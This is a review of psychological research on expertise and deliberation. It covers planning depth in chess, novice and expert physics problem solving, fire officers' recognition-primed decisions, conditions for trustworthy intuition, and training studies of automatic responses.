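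In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. The researchers also studied 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had played at least 100 games. The table shows the change from the first session to the fifth in the laboratory, and from the first 20 games to the last 20 on the app, calculated by multiplying the trends the researchers found by the length of the practice.

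| Measure | Laboratory | Mobile app |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength, in Elo points | +86 | +90 |
| Planning depth, in half-moves | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Share of features overlooked | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy of feature weights, as a correlation with true values | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Players in both groups planned a little over five half-moves ahead at first, and about one half-move further after practice. They didn't take longer to move, and laboratory players even moved slightly faster in later sessions. The laboratory players gained about 90 Elo points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Changes in the feature weights lowered their ratings by about 7 points. The weights are the closest thing in the model to cached values, so these players got better without improving their cached values. App users did improve theirs, but they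 had started with worse ones.

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Those with more time planned further ahead but didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which canceled out the benefit of planning further ahead. That explanation may be right, but it came from the same model whose measure of depth the experiment was meant to check.

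The absolute depth estimates are also uncertain. Players reported planning less far ahead than the model estimated, and the model often kept searching after its choice had stopped changing. A version that stopped sooner gave lower depths, but depth still rose with skill. This relation also held across 22 versions of the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that players might use features missing from the model, so some of the estimated depth could reflect learned patterns rather than deeper search, but they found no sign of this.

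A larger limitation is that the "experts" had only a few hours of practice. The study is good evidence that people plan further ahead as they move from beginner to competent player, but it can't show what happens after ten years, when a chess master has had time to store tens of thousands of patterns. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcomed the study as a contribution to the debate and noted that the game was relatively simple. The early increase in planning depth fits with *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which models newcomers as looking only a short way ahead and contrasts them with an experienced player who searches about five moves deep.

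Practice also improved memory for the features that matter in the game. In one example, trained players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row 84% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had never played. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that trained players see such features more clearly, which lets them judge more positions per second and so plan further ahead.

### When online players stop to think

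Even if strong players can search deeply, they may do so only when it is worth the time. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined this in over 12 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking in each position. The program chose one move after looking a single step ahead and another after a search to depth 15. The benefit of thinking was the difference between the two moves in the chance of winning, with the deep search judging both:

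benefit = U(move found by deep search) − U(move found by shallow search)

The benefit was zero if both searches chose the same move, and large if the shallow search chose a move that allowed a checkmate the deep search avoided.

Players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was greater. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. They also slowed down when the obvious move was best but several alternatives looked nearly as good, so they couldn't have known it was best without checking.

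Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the benefit of thinking, though Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. The difference remained when the researchers replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker human players, so it doesn't seem to arise simply because Stockfish plays more like a strong player. The data can't show how players decide that a position needs thought. They may recognize a kind of position that has caused trouble before, in which case a stored judgment would start the deliberation.

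*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) examines two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times. In one, thinking had no benefit by Stockfish's measure, and the strongest players chose better moves in less time than the weakest. In the other, a deeper search would raise the chance of winning by about 0.15. Both groups played this position better in games with longer time limits, but the weakest players improved much more. The strongest already chose quite good moves in the fastest games.

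Russek and colleagues found that strong players adjust their thinking time more, while Kuperwajs and colleagues found that weak players make more use of a longer time limit. Both can be true, because the first, larger study compared different positions, and the second, smaller one compared different time limits in the same position. A strong player can need less time for a given problem and still be better at picking out the problems that need time. The smaller study also covered only two positions, and online players choose their own time limits, so those who play slow games may differ from those who play fast ones.

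Another large study of chess errors, described in Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)*, found that time made no difference to error rates unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. The difficulty of the position mattered far more than skill. One extra bad option among five moves had about the same effect as a 600-point difference in rating. But if players spend longer on positions they find hard, as the Lichess data suggest, a simple comparison of time and errors will hide much of the benefit of thinking.

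### Recognition as a support for search

Stronger players can skip calculation in familiar or easy positions, where recognition replaces search. In complex positions, they tend to calculate more than weaker players and get through more possibilities in the same time. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that stronger players calculate less. Nobody has measured how much recognition and search each contribute to chess skill overall. Time-pressure studies probably can't measure this, because players with less time to search also lose the chance to recognize patterns in the positions they would have reached.

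*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) presents Gobet's computer model SEARCH, in which stored patterns could increase or reduce the amount of calculation. Templates could let a player search through familiar types of position as well as single moves, and the moves that patterns suggest make it easier to continue a line. But a player who already knows from a stored pattern that a position is good has less reason to look further. In the simulations, the average depth of search still rose with skill. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's stock in the model, 62% of the moves the program considered came from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. Nobody has measured these percentages in a person.

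The most direct evidence from people comes from experts who specialize in particular openings. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, players solved problems from their own specialty about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill. They also considered fewer possibilities and followed each one further than they did on unfamiliar problems. Their general ability was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from their stored knowledge, which let them ignore most of the options and follow the rest further.

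## Think-aloud studies of how experts and novices solve problems

De Groot had asked his chess players to think aloud, and in the 1970s psychologists began using the same method with people solving physics exercises. A textbook exercise takes only a few equations, and the order in which a solver uses them gives some evidence of how the solver chose them. The best-known conclusion from this work is that novices reason backward from the question while experts reason forward from the given facts. If so, practice may remove much of the need to think about the goal while solving a problem.

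### One problem solved in two directions

A 2-kilogram cart stands still on a frictionless track. A constant force of 6 newtons pushes it for 4 seconds. How fast is it moving at the end?

Two equations are enough. Force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), and for an object that starts from rest, speed equals acceleration times time (v = at).

A novice typically starts from the unknown, v. The equation v = at contains v, and the time is 4 seconds, but the problem doesn't give the acceleration. Finding the acceleration becomes a new goal, and the novice has to remember what it is for while working it out. F = ma contains the acceleration, and the problem gives the force and the mass, so a = 6/2 = 3 meters per second squared. The novice then goes back to the first equation and gets v = 3 × 4 = 12 meters per second. This is *means-ends analysis*, in which the solver compares the present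 state with the goal and chooses steps that reduce the difference.

An expert recognizes a constant force acting on an object at rest, works out the acceleration from the force and mass, and then works out the speed from the acceleration and time. This is called *working forward*. The equations and arithmetic are the same as the novice's, but the expert has no unfinished goal to keep in mind. However, working forward requires knowing which calculations are useful. For instance, the expert could also calculate the cart's weight from its mass, but that wouldn't help find its speed.

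### Two solvers and several computer models

The contrast goes back to *Individual differences in solving physics problems* (Simon and Simon, 1978), which describes one expert and one novice solving simple problems about motion in a straight line. According to *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981), the expert was about four times as fast and worked forward, while the novice worked backward. The novice usually stated a formula, rearranged it and then put in the numbers, whereas the expert often just stated the result.

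Simon and Simon also wrote two small computer programs, one to imitate each person. Both had basically the same equations. One program picked an equation when all but one of its quantities were known, and the other picked an equation because it contained the quantity to be found. This difference was enough to reproduce the order of each person's equations quite well, so the expert's advantage did not have to come from knowing more formulas.

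*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) extended the programs to problems involving forces and energy. The expert program also used details of the problem to choose between equations. When the acceleration and time were known, it calculated distance for an object falling or rolling from rest and speed otherwise, because the experts had shown the same preference. *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (1980), by the same researchers, connected this work with the idea from chess that familiar patterns suggest what to do.

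Despite the number of models, the evidence about people is limited. Simon and Simon studied only one expert and one novice. Also, a program that uses equations in the same order as a person may still select them by a different process.

### Sorting problems by how to solve them

If experts work forward because they recognize the type of problem, they should be able to name the type before solving it. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 mechanics problems on cards by how they would solve them. Participants sorted the cards without using pencil and paper.

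Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates sorted the problems mostly by the objects in them. All eight grouped two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students sorted the problems by physical laws. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked quite different but both required conservation of energy.

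The doctoral students also took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Chi and colleagues suggest that finding the underlying law took deeper processing, which would mean that expert recognition can take more work than a novice's first impression.

In another task, two physicists and two students with top grades described the basic approach they would take to each of 20 problems. On average, one physicist named a possible law after reading about a fifth of the text, then used the rest to check it. When a problem involved a block dropped from a height, she thought of conservation of energy, then looked for a definite start and end and for anything that would waste energy. The students either spoke in generalities or started solving the problem.

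Chi and colleagues concluded that experts have *schemas*, stored patterns for types of problem that include the usual way of solving them. Experts differ from novices by degree, though. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that experts mostly judged by underlying principles, but superficial similarities clearly made their judgments worse.

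### How repeated solving can become a direct rule

The psychologist John Anderson used his theory, ACT*, to explain how a learner moves from means-ends analysis to working forward. The theory describes skills as sets of production rules, the same kind of if-then rule that Chase and Simon used to link chess patterns with moves. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) compares the role of these rules to that of stimulus-response links in older theories of learning. At first, a student knows F = ma as a fact and needs a general method to use it. With repeated use, the fact becomes part of a rule: if you know the force and the mass, calculate the acceleration. Rules that regularly follow one another can also merge, so that the student goes straight from force, mass and time to speed. Anderson called this process *knowledge compilation*.

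Jill Larkin's program Able is a simple example of caching. It starts by working backward. Each time it uses an equation successfully, it stores a new rule with the known quantities as the condition and the newly found quantity as the result. After enough problems, it works forward because these rules have replaced the backward steps. Chi and colleagues point out that Able learns each rule from a single success, which is unrealistic for people, and that it can't merge several rules into one.

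People can also solve many problems without learning much. Aditomo describes experiments that John Sweller, Robert Mawer and Walter Howe published in 1982. Undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only multiplication by 3 and subtraction of 69. To get from 31 to 3, for example, they could go through 93, 24 and 72. Every problem could be solved by simply alternating the two moves, but the students had trouble noticing this even after solving many problems.

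Sweller argues in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) that means-ends analysis uses up mental capacity that a learner needs to acquire a schema. A student who concentrates on the gap between the current number and the target can reach the target without looking at the pattern of moves. Likourezos and Kalyuga cite many studies in which novices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems with little guidance. This advantage can reverse for more experienced learners.

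Compilation and Sweller's results are compatible if people easily store single steps through practice but not the pattern that connects them. Repeated deliberation would then not guarantee that a person stores the general lesson. A student who learns from worked examples, however, may store a method without having worked it out.

### Forward reasoning in medical diagnosis

Patel and Groen found a similar contrast in 1986 among seven cardiologists. The patient in their written case was a 27-year-old man with fever, chills, a heart murmur, a brief loss of vision in one eye and puncture wounds in his arm. He also mentioned a recent cat bite. The correct diagnosis was acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart.

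The cardiologists who diagnosed the patient correctly gave explanations that reasoned forward from the findings. For example, the puncture wounds suggested injected drugs, which suggested a bacterial infection, and the murmur suggested a leaking aortic valve. Those who got the diagnosis wrong tended to mix forward and backward reasoning, starting from a broad hypothesis and then fitting the findings to it.

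This doesn't show that reasoning forward made the diagnoses accurate. A physician who recognizes the disease can easily go from findings to causes, while one who doesn't has to try out hypotheses. The physicians also gave their explanations after reading the case, and people may explain a conclusion in a different order from the one in which they reached it.

In *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization in Diagnostic Explanation*, Patel, Arocha and Groen (1987) gave the endocarditis case to six cardiologists, six psychiatrists and six surgeons. All six cardiologists explained the problem with the aortic valve, but only two psychiatrists and two surgeons did. One psychiatrist attributed the fever to the drugs, not to an infection from the needle, and ignored the heart. Physicians tended to reason forward about the parts of the case they knew well. When parts were unfamiliar or uncertain,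 they ignored them or explained them by reasoning backward. Some switched direction several times.

The psychiatrist's mistake came from a stored perception, not a cached value: a familiar pattern drew his attention to the wrong explanation.

### Experts on problems that are hard for them

Physicists also return to means-ends analysis and careful planning when problems get harder, according to earlier work by Larkin that Chi and colleagues cite. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* describes a similar view of medicine, in which physicians need a deliberate strategy only for difficult cases and otherwise recognize a pattern or retrieve the answer directly.

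The usual comparison gives experts and novices the same exercise. An introductory exercise is routine for a physicist who has taught it for years but a real problem for a student, so the comparison is also between familiar and unfamiliar work, which weakens it. The results are good evidence that people deliberate less about a given problem as they master it. They can't show that experts deliberate less overall, because experts may spend the time they save on harder problems.

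Chi, Glaser and Rees got much less clear results when they recorded two physics professors and two first-year students with top grades solving five college-level problems. The professors made fewer errors on average, but the better student solved four and a half of the five. On problems they solved correctly, he took about 7 minutes on average and the professors about 9. The number of equations didn't distinguish the groups either. Larkin had found that experts produce equations in quick bursts, as though recalling them in chunks. Here, if anything, the students did this more, and they said they wrote down every related equation they could think of when they got stuck. A study of four people can't overturn the earlier findings, but this one does show that bursts of equations can come from being stuck as well as from recalling chunks.

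### What experts leave unsaid

Think-aloud studies can miss the automatic steps in a skill. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, propose that people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to in short-term memory. If a step has become automatic, its result may reach attention while the step itself does not. For example, Hambrick (1998), summarizing work by Larkin and colleagues, writes that experts mention the acceleration they are about to use but not the equation it came from.

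Compilation therefore predicts that experts will be silent, but their silence is weak evidence of compilation, because an expert may have applied a stored rule or may have reasoned too quickly to report it. An expert could even plan backward from the question in a second or two, then carry out the plan forward and write the same equations as someone who had worked forward from the start.

Simon and Simon's expert also made only about one comment per problem on how the work was going, compared with the novice's five. He may have checked his work less or had less trouble to comment on. Sorting tasks avoid some of this ambiguity because people don't have to describe each step. But they test whether someone can identify a suitable method, not how much they need to deliberate to carry it out.

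### If the question changed

A schema stores a method for reaching a goal, and these studies rarely tested whether solvers would abandon the method when the goal changed. Suppose the question about the cart asked for its momentum, which is mass times speed. Multiplying force by time gives the answer in one step: 6 × 4 = 24 kilogram-meters per second. Someone with a strong habit of calculating acceleration from force and mass might still find the acceleration, then the speed, and then multiply the mass by the speed, 2 × 12. They would get the right answer but would not have needed to calculate the acceleration.

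Whether this happens may depend on a compiled rule's conditions. Able's rules depend only on which quantities are known, so they would apply whatever the question was. Many of the rules in Larkin and colleagues' models also require a goal, which keeps a program that is using energy from switching to a force equation halfway through. These rules stop applying when the goal no longer applies. The think-aloud records don't show which kind of rule people store.

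The sorting research comes closest to a test. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser made a second set of 20 problems, including a pair that were identical except for the question but needed different laws, so someone who sorts by physical law should separate them. A physics professor's groups matched the researchers' analysis for all but one of the 20 problems, which suggests that the question helps to determine which schema an expert uses. However, he had already thought at length about how to solve each problem, and nobody changed the question after he had started on a solution.

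One professor in the think-aloud study abandoned an unnecessary step without prompting. He had calculated a value that the problem didn't require before he realized that the problem was simpler than he had thought. The short solution then took him about a minute and 20 seconds. He clearly didn't want the extra value for its own sake, but a single case can't show how often experts fail to notice that a step is unnecessary. Measuring that requires experiments that deliberately change the rules or the goal.

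## Field studies of recognition-primed decisions

An officer in charge at a fire may have less than a minute to choose what to do, and the goal can change from putting out the fire to getting people out of the building. Chess problems and physics exercises have fixed goals and usually allow time to think. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues set out to learn how fire officers decide. In most cases the officers reported considering just one option, although the researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two.

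### Interviews with fire officers

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe interviews with 26 officers with 12 to 37 years of experience. Each interview covered a difficult or unusual incident. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer had seen and wanted at each point, what other options had come to mind, and what a less experienced officer might have done.

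The interviews covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have acted differently. Three of the incidents were stages of one very large fire at an oil pumping station, which the table shows separately.

| How the officer decided | Other incidents | Pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a typical situation | 114 | 10 |
| Remembered one particular past incident | 3 | 0 |
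| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 |
| Worked out a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 134 | 22 |

Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 decision points (just under 12%). Even then, they usually based the choice on a single consideration. One officer who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away chose a ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because it was safer. Officers estimated that 78% of their decisions took under a minute, not counting the time they spent working out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues thought was often the most important part.

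At the pumping station, burning oil sent up flames more than 50 feet high, and the fire companies from six small towns had never seen a fire like it. They argued for days over what to do, until they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and immediately saw what was needed. The fire companies' long deliberation resembles the physicists' return to planning on hard problems. But unfamiliarity may not be the only reason the officers compared more options, because they were also deciding in groups and often had hours to do it.

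### How far to trust the counts

Klein and colleagues tried to avoid leading the officers by asking first about rules and comparisons, and turning to other explanations only when they found neither. The officers often insisted that they had not considered the options the interviewers suggested. Since the researchers had expected comparisons, the officers probably weren't just telling them what they wanted to hear. But the officers were relying on memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old, so they could easily have forgotten an alternative they dismissed in a second.

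The coding matters more. A moment counted as a decision point even if the officer had seen no alternative, provided the interviewers could think of one, including an option that only a novice would be foolish enough to try. Counting more of these moments makes comparison look rarer. The researchers read and criticized each other's coding but never measured how often two coders would agree. They also report 18 comparisons in one place and 16 in another. I would take the 12% only as evidence that officers seldom compared options.

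The study also had no novices, and some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could interview, so it can't show that officers compare options less as they gain experience. A novice with 30 seconds to act might think of only one option too, though a worse one. The researchers didn't score whether the decisions were correct, and they presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for their model.

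### Recognition followed by a check

The model describes a *recognition-primed decision*, in which a person recognizes a situation as typical, takes the action that fits and checks it by imagining the outcome. It has four steps:

1. The officer matches the cues, the goals and the likely causes to a familiar type of situation. The cues might include the color of the smoke and the kind of building.
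2. The match brings expectations about what will happen next. It also brings a typical action to mind, with one or more backups behind it.
3. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the action in this particular place.
4. If the action seems to work, the officer goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the officer tries to repair it, and if that fails, moves on to the next action.

The expectations can warn an officer that the match is wrong. One captain led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on the flames he could see, but the room stayed very hot and was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within about a minute. The main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect was unusual.

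Steps 3 and 4 are deliberation, because the officer works out at the time of choice what an action would lead to. A chess player does much the same when following a single line of play, and Klein and colleagues compare their officers with de Groot's grandmasters. They report that officers recognized a typical situation in over 80% of cases. In most of those cases the officer apparently acted at once, but some may have involved deliberation. The researchers counted comparisons between options. They called imagining the outcome a common strategy but didn't count how often officers used it.

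### A rescue from a highway sign

In one incident, a semiconscious woman had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The officer in charge recognized that the rescue called for a harness, and he first thought of the standard one. It straps on from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined attaching the harness from behind and thought it would strain her back, which tests the next day confirmed.

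He next considered the usual backup, a rescue strap, but it had the same problem, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It fastens from behind with one buckle, so he called for it, less than a minute after arriving at the scene.

The officer had considered four ideas one after another without comparing any two of them. The harness was a stored action, and he dropped it as soon as he saw that it wouldn't work here. But he could check only the options he thought of, and only for problems he thought to imagine. He didn't foresee that the ladder belt, which is made to fit over a thick protective coat, would be too loose on a slim woman. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Afterward he realized that he could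 have secured her with a rope tied around her wrists. The idea hadn't come to mind because ropes were no longer a standard rescue tool.

Klein and colleagues also noticed something closer to a cached instrumental value. They thought commanders tended to keep fighting a fire too long because they were so intent on extinguishing it. Putting out a fire is normally a way to save people and property, but sometimes it stops being a good one. When a restaurant fire spread through a downtown high-rise, the commander gave up the building and moved his crews to the alleys around it to protect the rest of the block. A subordinate disagreed sharply and wanted to keep fighting the original fire. The researchers didn't check whether this difference between commander and subordinate was typical.

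### Testing the first idea

According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical assertion is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested this with chess players in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, without relying on anyone's memory of a fire. They concluded, according to *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*, that highly skilled players think of moves in order of quality, starting with the strongest.

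Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested the idea with teenage handball players in *Take The First* (2003). As Bennis and Pachur describe the procedure in *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win* (2011), the players watched a video of an attack, which froze after ten seconds, and named the first option that came to mind. They then had 45 seconds to list other options and pick the best. Four coaches of professional-level teams rated the options and judged the first ones appropriate more often than later ones. The players kept their first option about 60% of the time, and would have done better on average if they had always kept it.

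This is good evidence that moderately experienced people can have good first ideas. It is weaker evidence against deliberation, because the players spent the extra time listing alternatives. In the recognition-primed model, people instead imagine how their first option would turn out, and the experiment didn't test whether that helps. The coaches' ratings were also expert judgments, so a first option may have scored well partly because it was conventional.

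Two recent chess studies suggest that good first ideas depend on skill. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition*, 34 players had 15 seconds to choose a move, then almost five more minutes to list candidate moves and make a final choice. The ten masters' first candidates were better than their second and third, and the extra time didn't improve their choices. The weaker players' candidates showed no such order, and their choices did improve with time. This needn't conflict with Moxley and colleagues' earlier finding that strong players gain from thinking longer, because the stronger group in that study had an average rating about 300 points below these masters. But ten masters and four positions are too few to rule out some benefit from deliberation. The masters also listed slightly more candidates than the weakest group, 3.6 on average against 2.8. That difference could be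 due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that experts consider fewer options.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, aiming to recruit from the lower end of the earlier skill range. The lower-rated players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones, and Raab and colleagues concluded that taking the first idea becomes reliable only at higher skill. However, quick choices were no worse than considered ones, so the study didn't reproduce the benefit that weaker players had earlier gained from extra time. Both studies used the same four positions, so it's hard to know how far either result generalizes.

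Oddly, teenage handball players had good first ideas but fairly strong chess players did not. This may be because a handball player with the ball has only a few options, mainly shooting or passing to one of five teammates, while a chess player has many more.

### The Dreyfus brothers' stronger claim

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, went further than Klein. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that an expert's skill does not rest on reasoning at all, not even on rules that the expert once learned and now applies quickly. They described five stages of skill, from the novice, who follows explicit rules, through the competent performer, who deliberately chooses a plan, to the expert, who simply sees what to do. Experts may still reflect when they have time and the stakes are high, but they question their intuition rather than calculate an answer.

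Many of the fire officers' decisions fit this description, since the officers said they had just acted. The highway rescue fits less well, because the officer rejected the harness after working out what it would do to the woman's back, which looks a lot like reasoning. The Dreyfus brothers could reply that he was questioning an intuition, or that the situation was too unusual to count as one he had mastered. Either reply weakens the claim, because skilled work regularly includes unusual situations. Some researchers who study top performers reject the claim even for familiar situations. The interviews can't settle the matter, just as experts' silence couldn't settle it in the think-aloud studies.

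### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments, including those of professionals, are often wrong. He and Klein expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on most points. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to information in memory that supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough that cues are reliably linked to outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

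Firefighting and some nursing meet both conditions reasonably well. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers worked out which signs the nurses were using, some of which were the opposite of those in adults. By contrast, nobody can learn to pick underpriced stocks from public information if prices already reflect it. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than people who read the newspapers. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where a skilled player makes better bets but doesn't win every hand.

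A review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, so the conditions for expertise apply to particular tasks rather than whole professions.

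Kahneman and Klein's argument risks circularity, because they infer that long-term politics is unpredictable partly from the experts' failure to predict it. If failure always counted as a sign of an irregular environment, no result could contradict them. A separate test of regularity helps, such as whether a statistical formula can predict the outcome. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat professionals in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. Where a formula won, the professionals had evidently missed some regularity or used it inconsistently. Field researchers rarely make this comparison. They usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion, which can pick out the best person in a department without showing how good that person is.

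People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is sound. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he understood each one, even though the results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Experts can be good at noticing when a situation looks wrong, as the captain did in the burning house, but Kahneman and Klein see no sign that experts are equally good at noticing when their own judgment has a poor basis.

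The two conditions help predict whether a stored judgment was accurate when the expert learned it. They don't directly cover what happens if the world later changes, but the feedback that taught the expert the judgment should also help correct it. A fire officer expects the smoke to turn white within about a minute if the water is reaching the heart of the fire, and if it doesn't, he knows something is wrong. A financial analyst may wait years for clear feedback on a long-term judgment.

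## Training experiments on automatic responses and habits

Klein and colleagues interviewed fire officers who were already experts, so the researchers could not watch the officers' responses become quick. Other psychologists train people on an unfamiliar task and record every trial. This shows how much practice it takes to produce automaticity, in which a response is quick, needs little attention, and is hard to suppress. They can also change the task afterward and measure how long the old response lasts.

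### Searching for letters and digits

In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) describe experiments in which people searched for characters on a screen. Before each trial, a person memorized up to four characters. The person then saw twenty displays in quick succession, each with up to four characters, and had to respond on seeing a memorized one. Memorized characters that appeared in the displays were targets, and the other characters were distractors. Someone who had memorized four characters and saw two at a time might need eight comparisons per display. Shiffrin and Schneider called this number the load.

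The most important factor was whether characters kept the same role, target or distractor, from trial to trial. Under *consistent mapping*, targets always came from one set, such as digits, and distractors from another, such as consonants. Under *varied mapping*, both came from the same set, so the letter J might be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

With varied mapping, people did much worse as the load rose, as though they were checking the characters one by one. With consistent mapping, the load made almost no difference, and even the heaviest load was easier than the lightest load with varied mapping. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that practice had made the targets attract attention by themselves, so people no longer had to search for them.

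To watch this develop, they trained four new people using only consonants. Two looked for letters from the first half of the alphabet among letters from the second half, and two did the opposite. The participants found just over half of the targets at first and about 90% after 1,500 trials. They said they rehearsed the memorized letters for about the first 600 trials and afterward only glanced at them.

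After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants. Performance fell well below its level on the first trials. Participants had originally needed about 900 trials to reach a 90% success rate, but about 2,100 after the swap.

Digits and consonants swapped roles for four other people, who had already done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier experiments. All four expected to do as well as before, but on trials with two targets, their rate of finding both dropped from about 80% to about 20% and recovered little or not at all over more than 1,500 trials. They did better when the displays slowed down, but apparently by deliberately looking for any digit or any letter. After 30 blocks of practice, they still showed no clear sign of automatic detection.

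People probably did worse than beginners because the old targets still drew their attention after becoming distractors. Shiffrin and Schneider checked this by having the same four people do a varied-mapping search in which every character, target or distractor, was a former target. Their performance was as good as it had been before the swap. Deliberate search evidently still worked when everything on the screen attracted attention equally.

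These participants knew the new rule and were trying to follow it, but they still tended to notice certain shapes. This tendency was a stored perception, not a judgment that the shapes were worth finding. Each experiment had only four participants, but a fall from 80% to 20% is hard to attribute to chance.

### Remembering an answer instead of working it out

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), Gordon Logan proposed that people store a separate memory, or instance, each time they do a task. In his theory, practice adds more of these memories, and a response is automatic when it comes from them rather than from a calculation.

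The standard example is alphabet arithmetic. In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic*, Logan and Klapp (1991) asked people to verify equations such as A + 2 = C, meaning that C comes two letters after A. A beginner has to count through the alphabet, and each attempt leaves a memory of the answer. When the same problem comes up again, counting and remembering start together, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

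Some invented figures show how the race between counting and memory changes with practice. Suppose counting takes two seconds, and each stored instance has a 2% chance of coming to mind within one second and a 10% chance within two. With *n* instances, the chance that at least one comes to mind before the count is finished is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

| Stored instances | Memory beats counting | Answer within one second |
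|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 40 | 99% | 55% |

In the example, the person shifts from counting to remembering because having more memories makes it more likely that one of them comes back quickly. Counting itself gets no faster, and the person never decides to give it up. Answers keep getting faster even after nearly all of them come from memory.

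The theory explains why consistency matters, since old memories would be useless if the right answer kept changing. The thesis *A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity* tested the idea with a memory-search task in which an interruption sometimes kept people from rehearsing the memorized items. With consistent practice, the effects of the number of items and of the interruption shrank together. That is what one would expect if people had stopped going through the list and were retrieving the answer directly.

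Instance theory's claim that calculation and memory race to produce an answer is more doubtful. The psychologist Timothy Rickard trained people on made-up arithmetic and found that they had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. The theory predicts that response times fall along one smooth curve, steep at first and then flatter. Rickard found such a curve for calculated answers and another for remembered ones, but not for the two combined. He proposed instead that people either calculate or remember, because their attention is too limited to do both at once.

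The difference matters for catching errors. In Logan's race model, the calculation is already under way when memory supplies an answer, so a person who waited a moment could compare the two answers. If Rickard is right, the person has only the remembered answer unless they choose to calculate.

Rickard also found that learning was highly specific to the practiced problems. A store of instances is therefore more like Shannon's imagined dictionary of chess moves than a learned mapping that can handle new positions. Researchers have since applied the theory to reading, typing and, in *motor control for instance*, movements as basic as reaching and standing.

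Researchers can't use alphabet arithmetic to study what happens when a stored response stops being useful, because C will always be two letters after A. They need a task in which they can remove the reason for responding.

### Rats that keep pressing a lever

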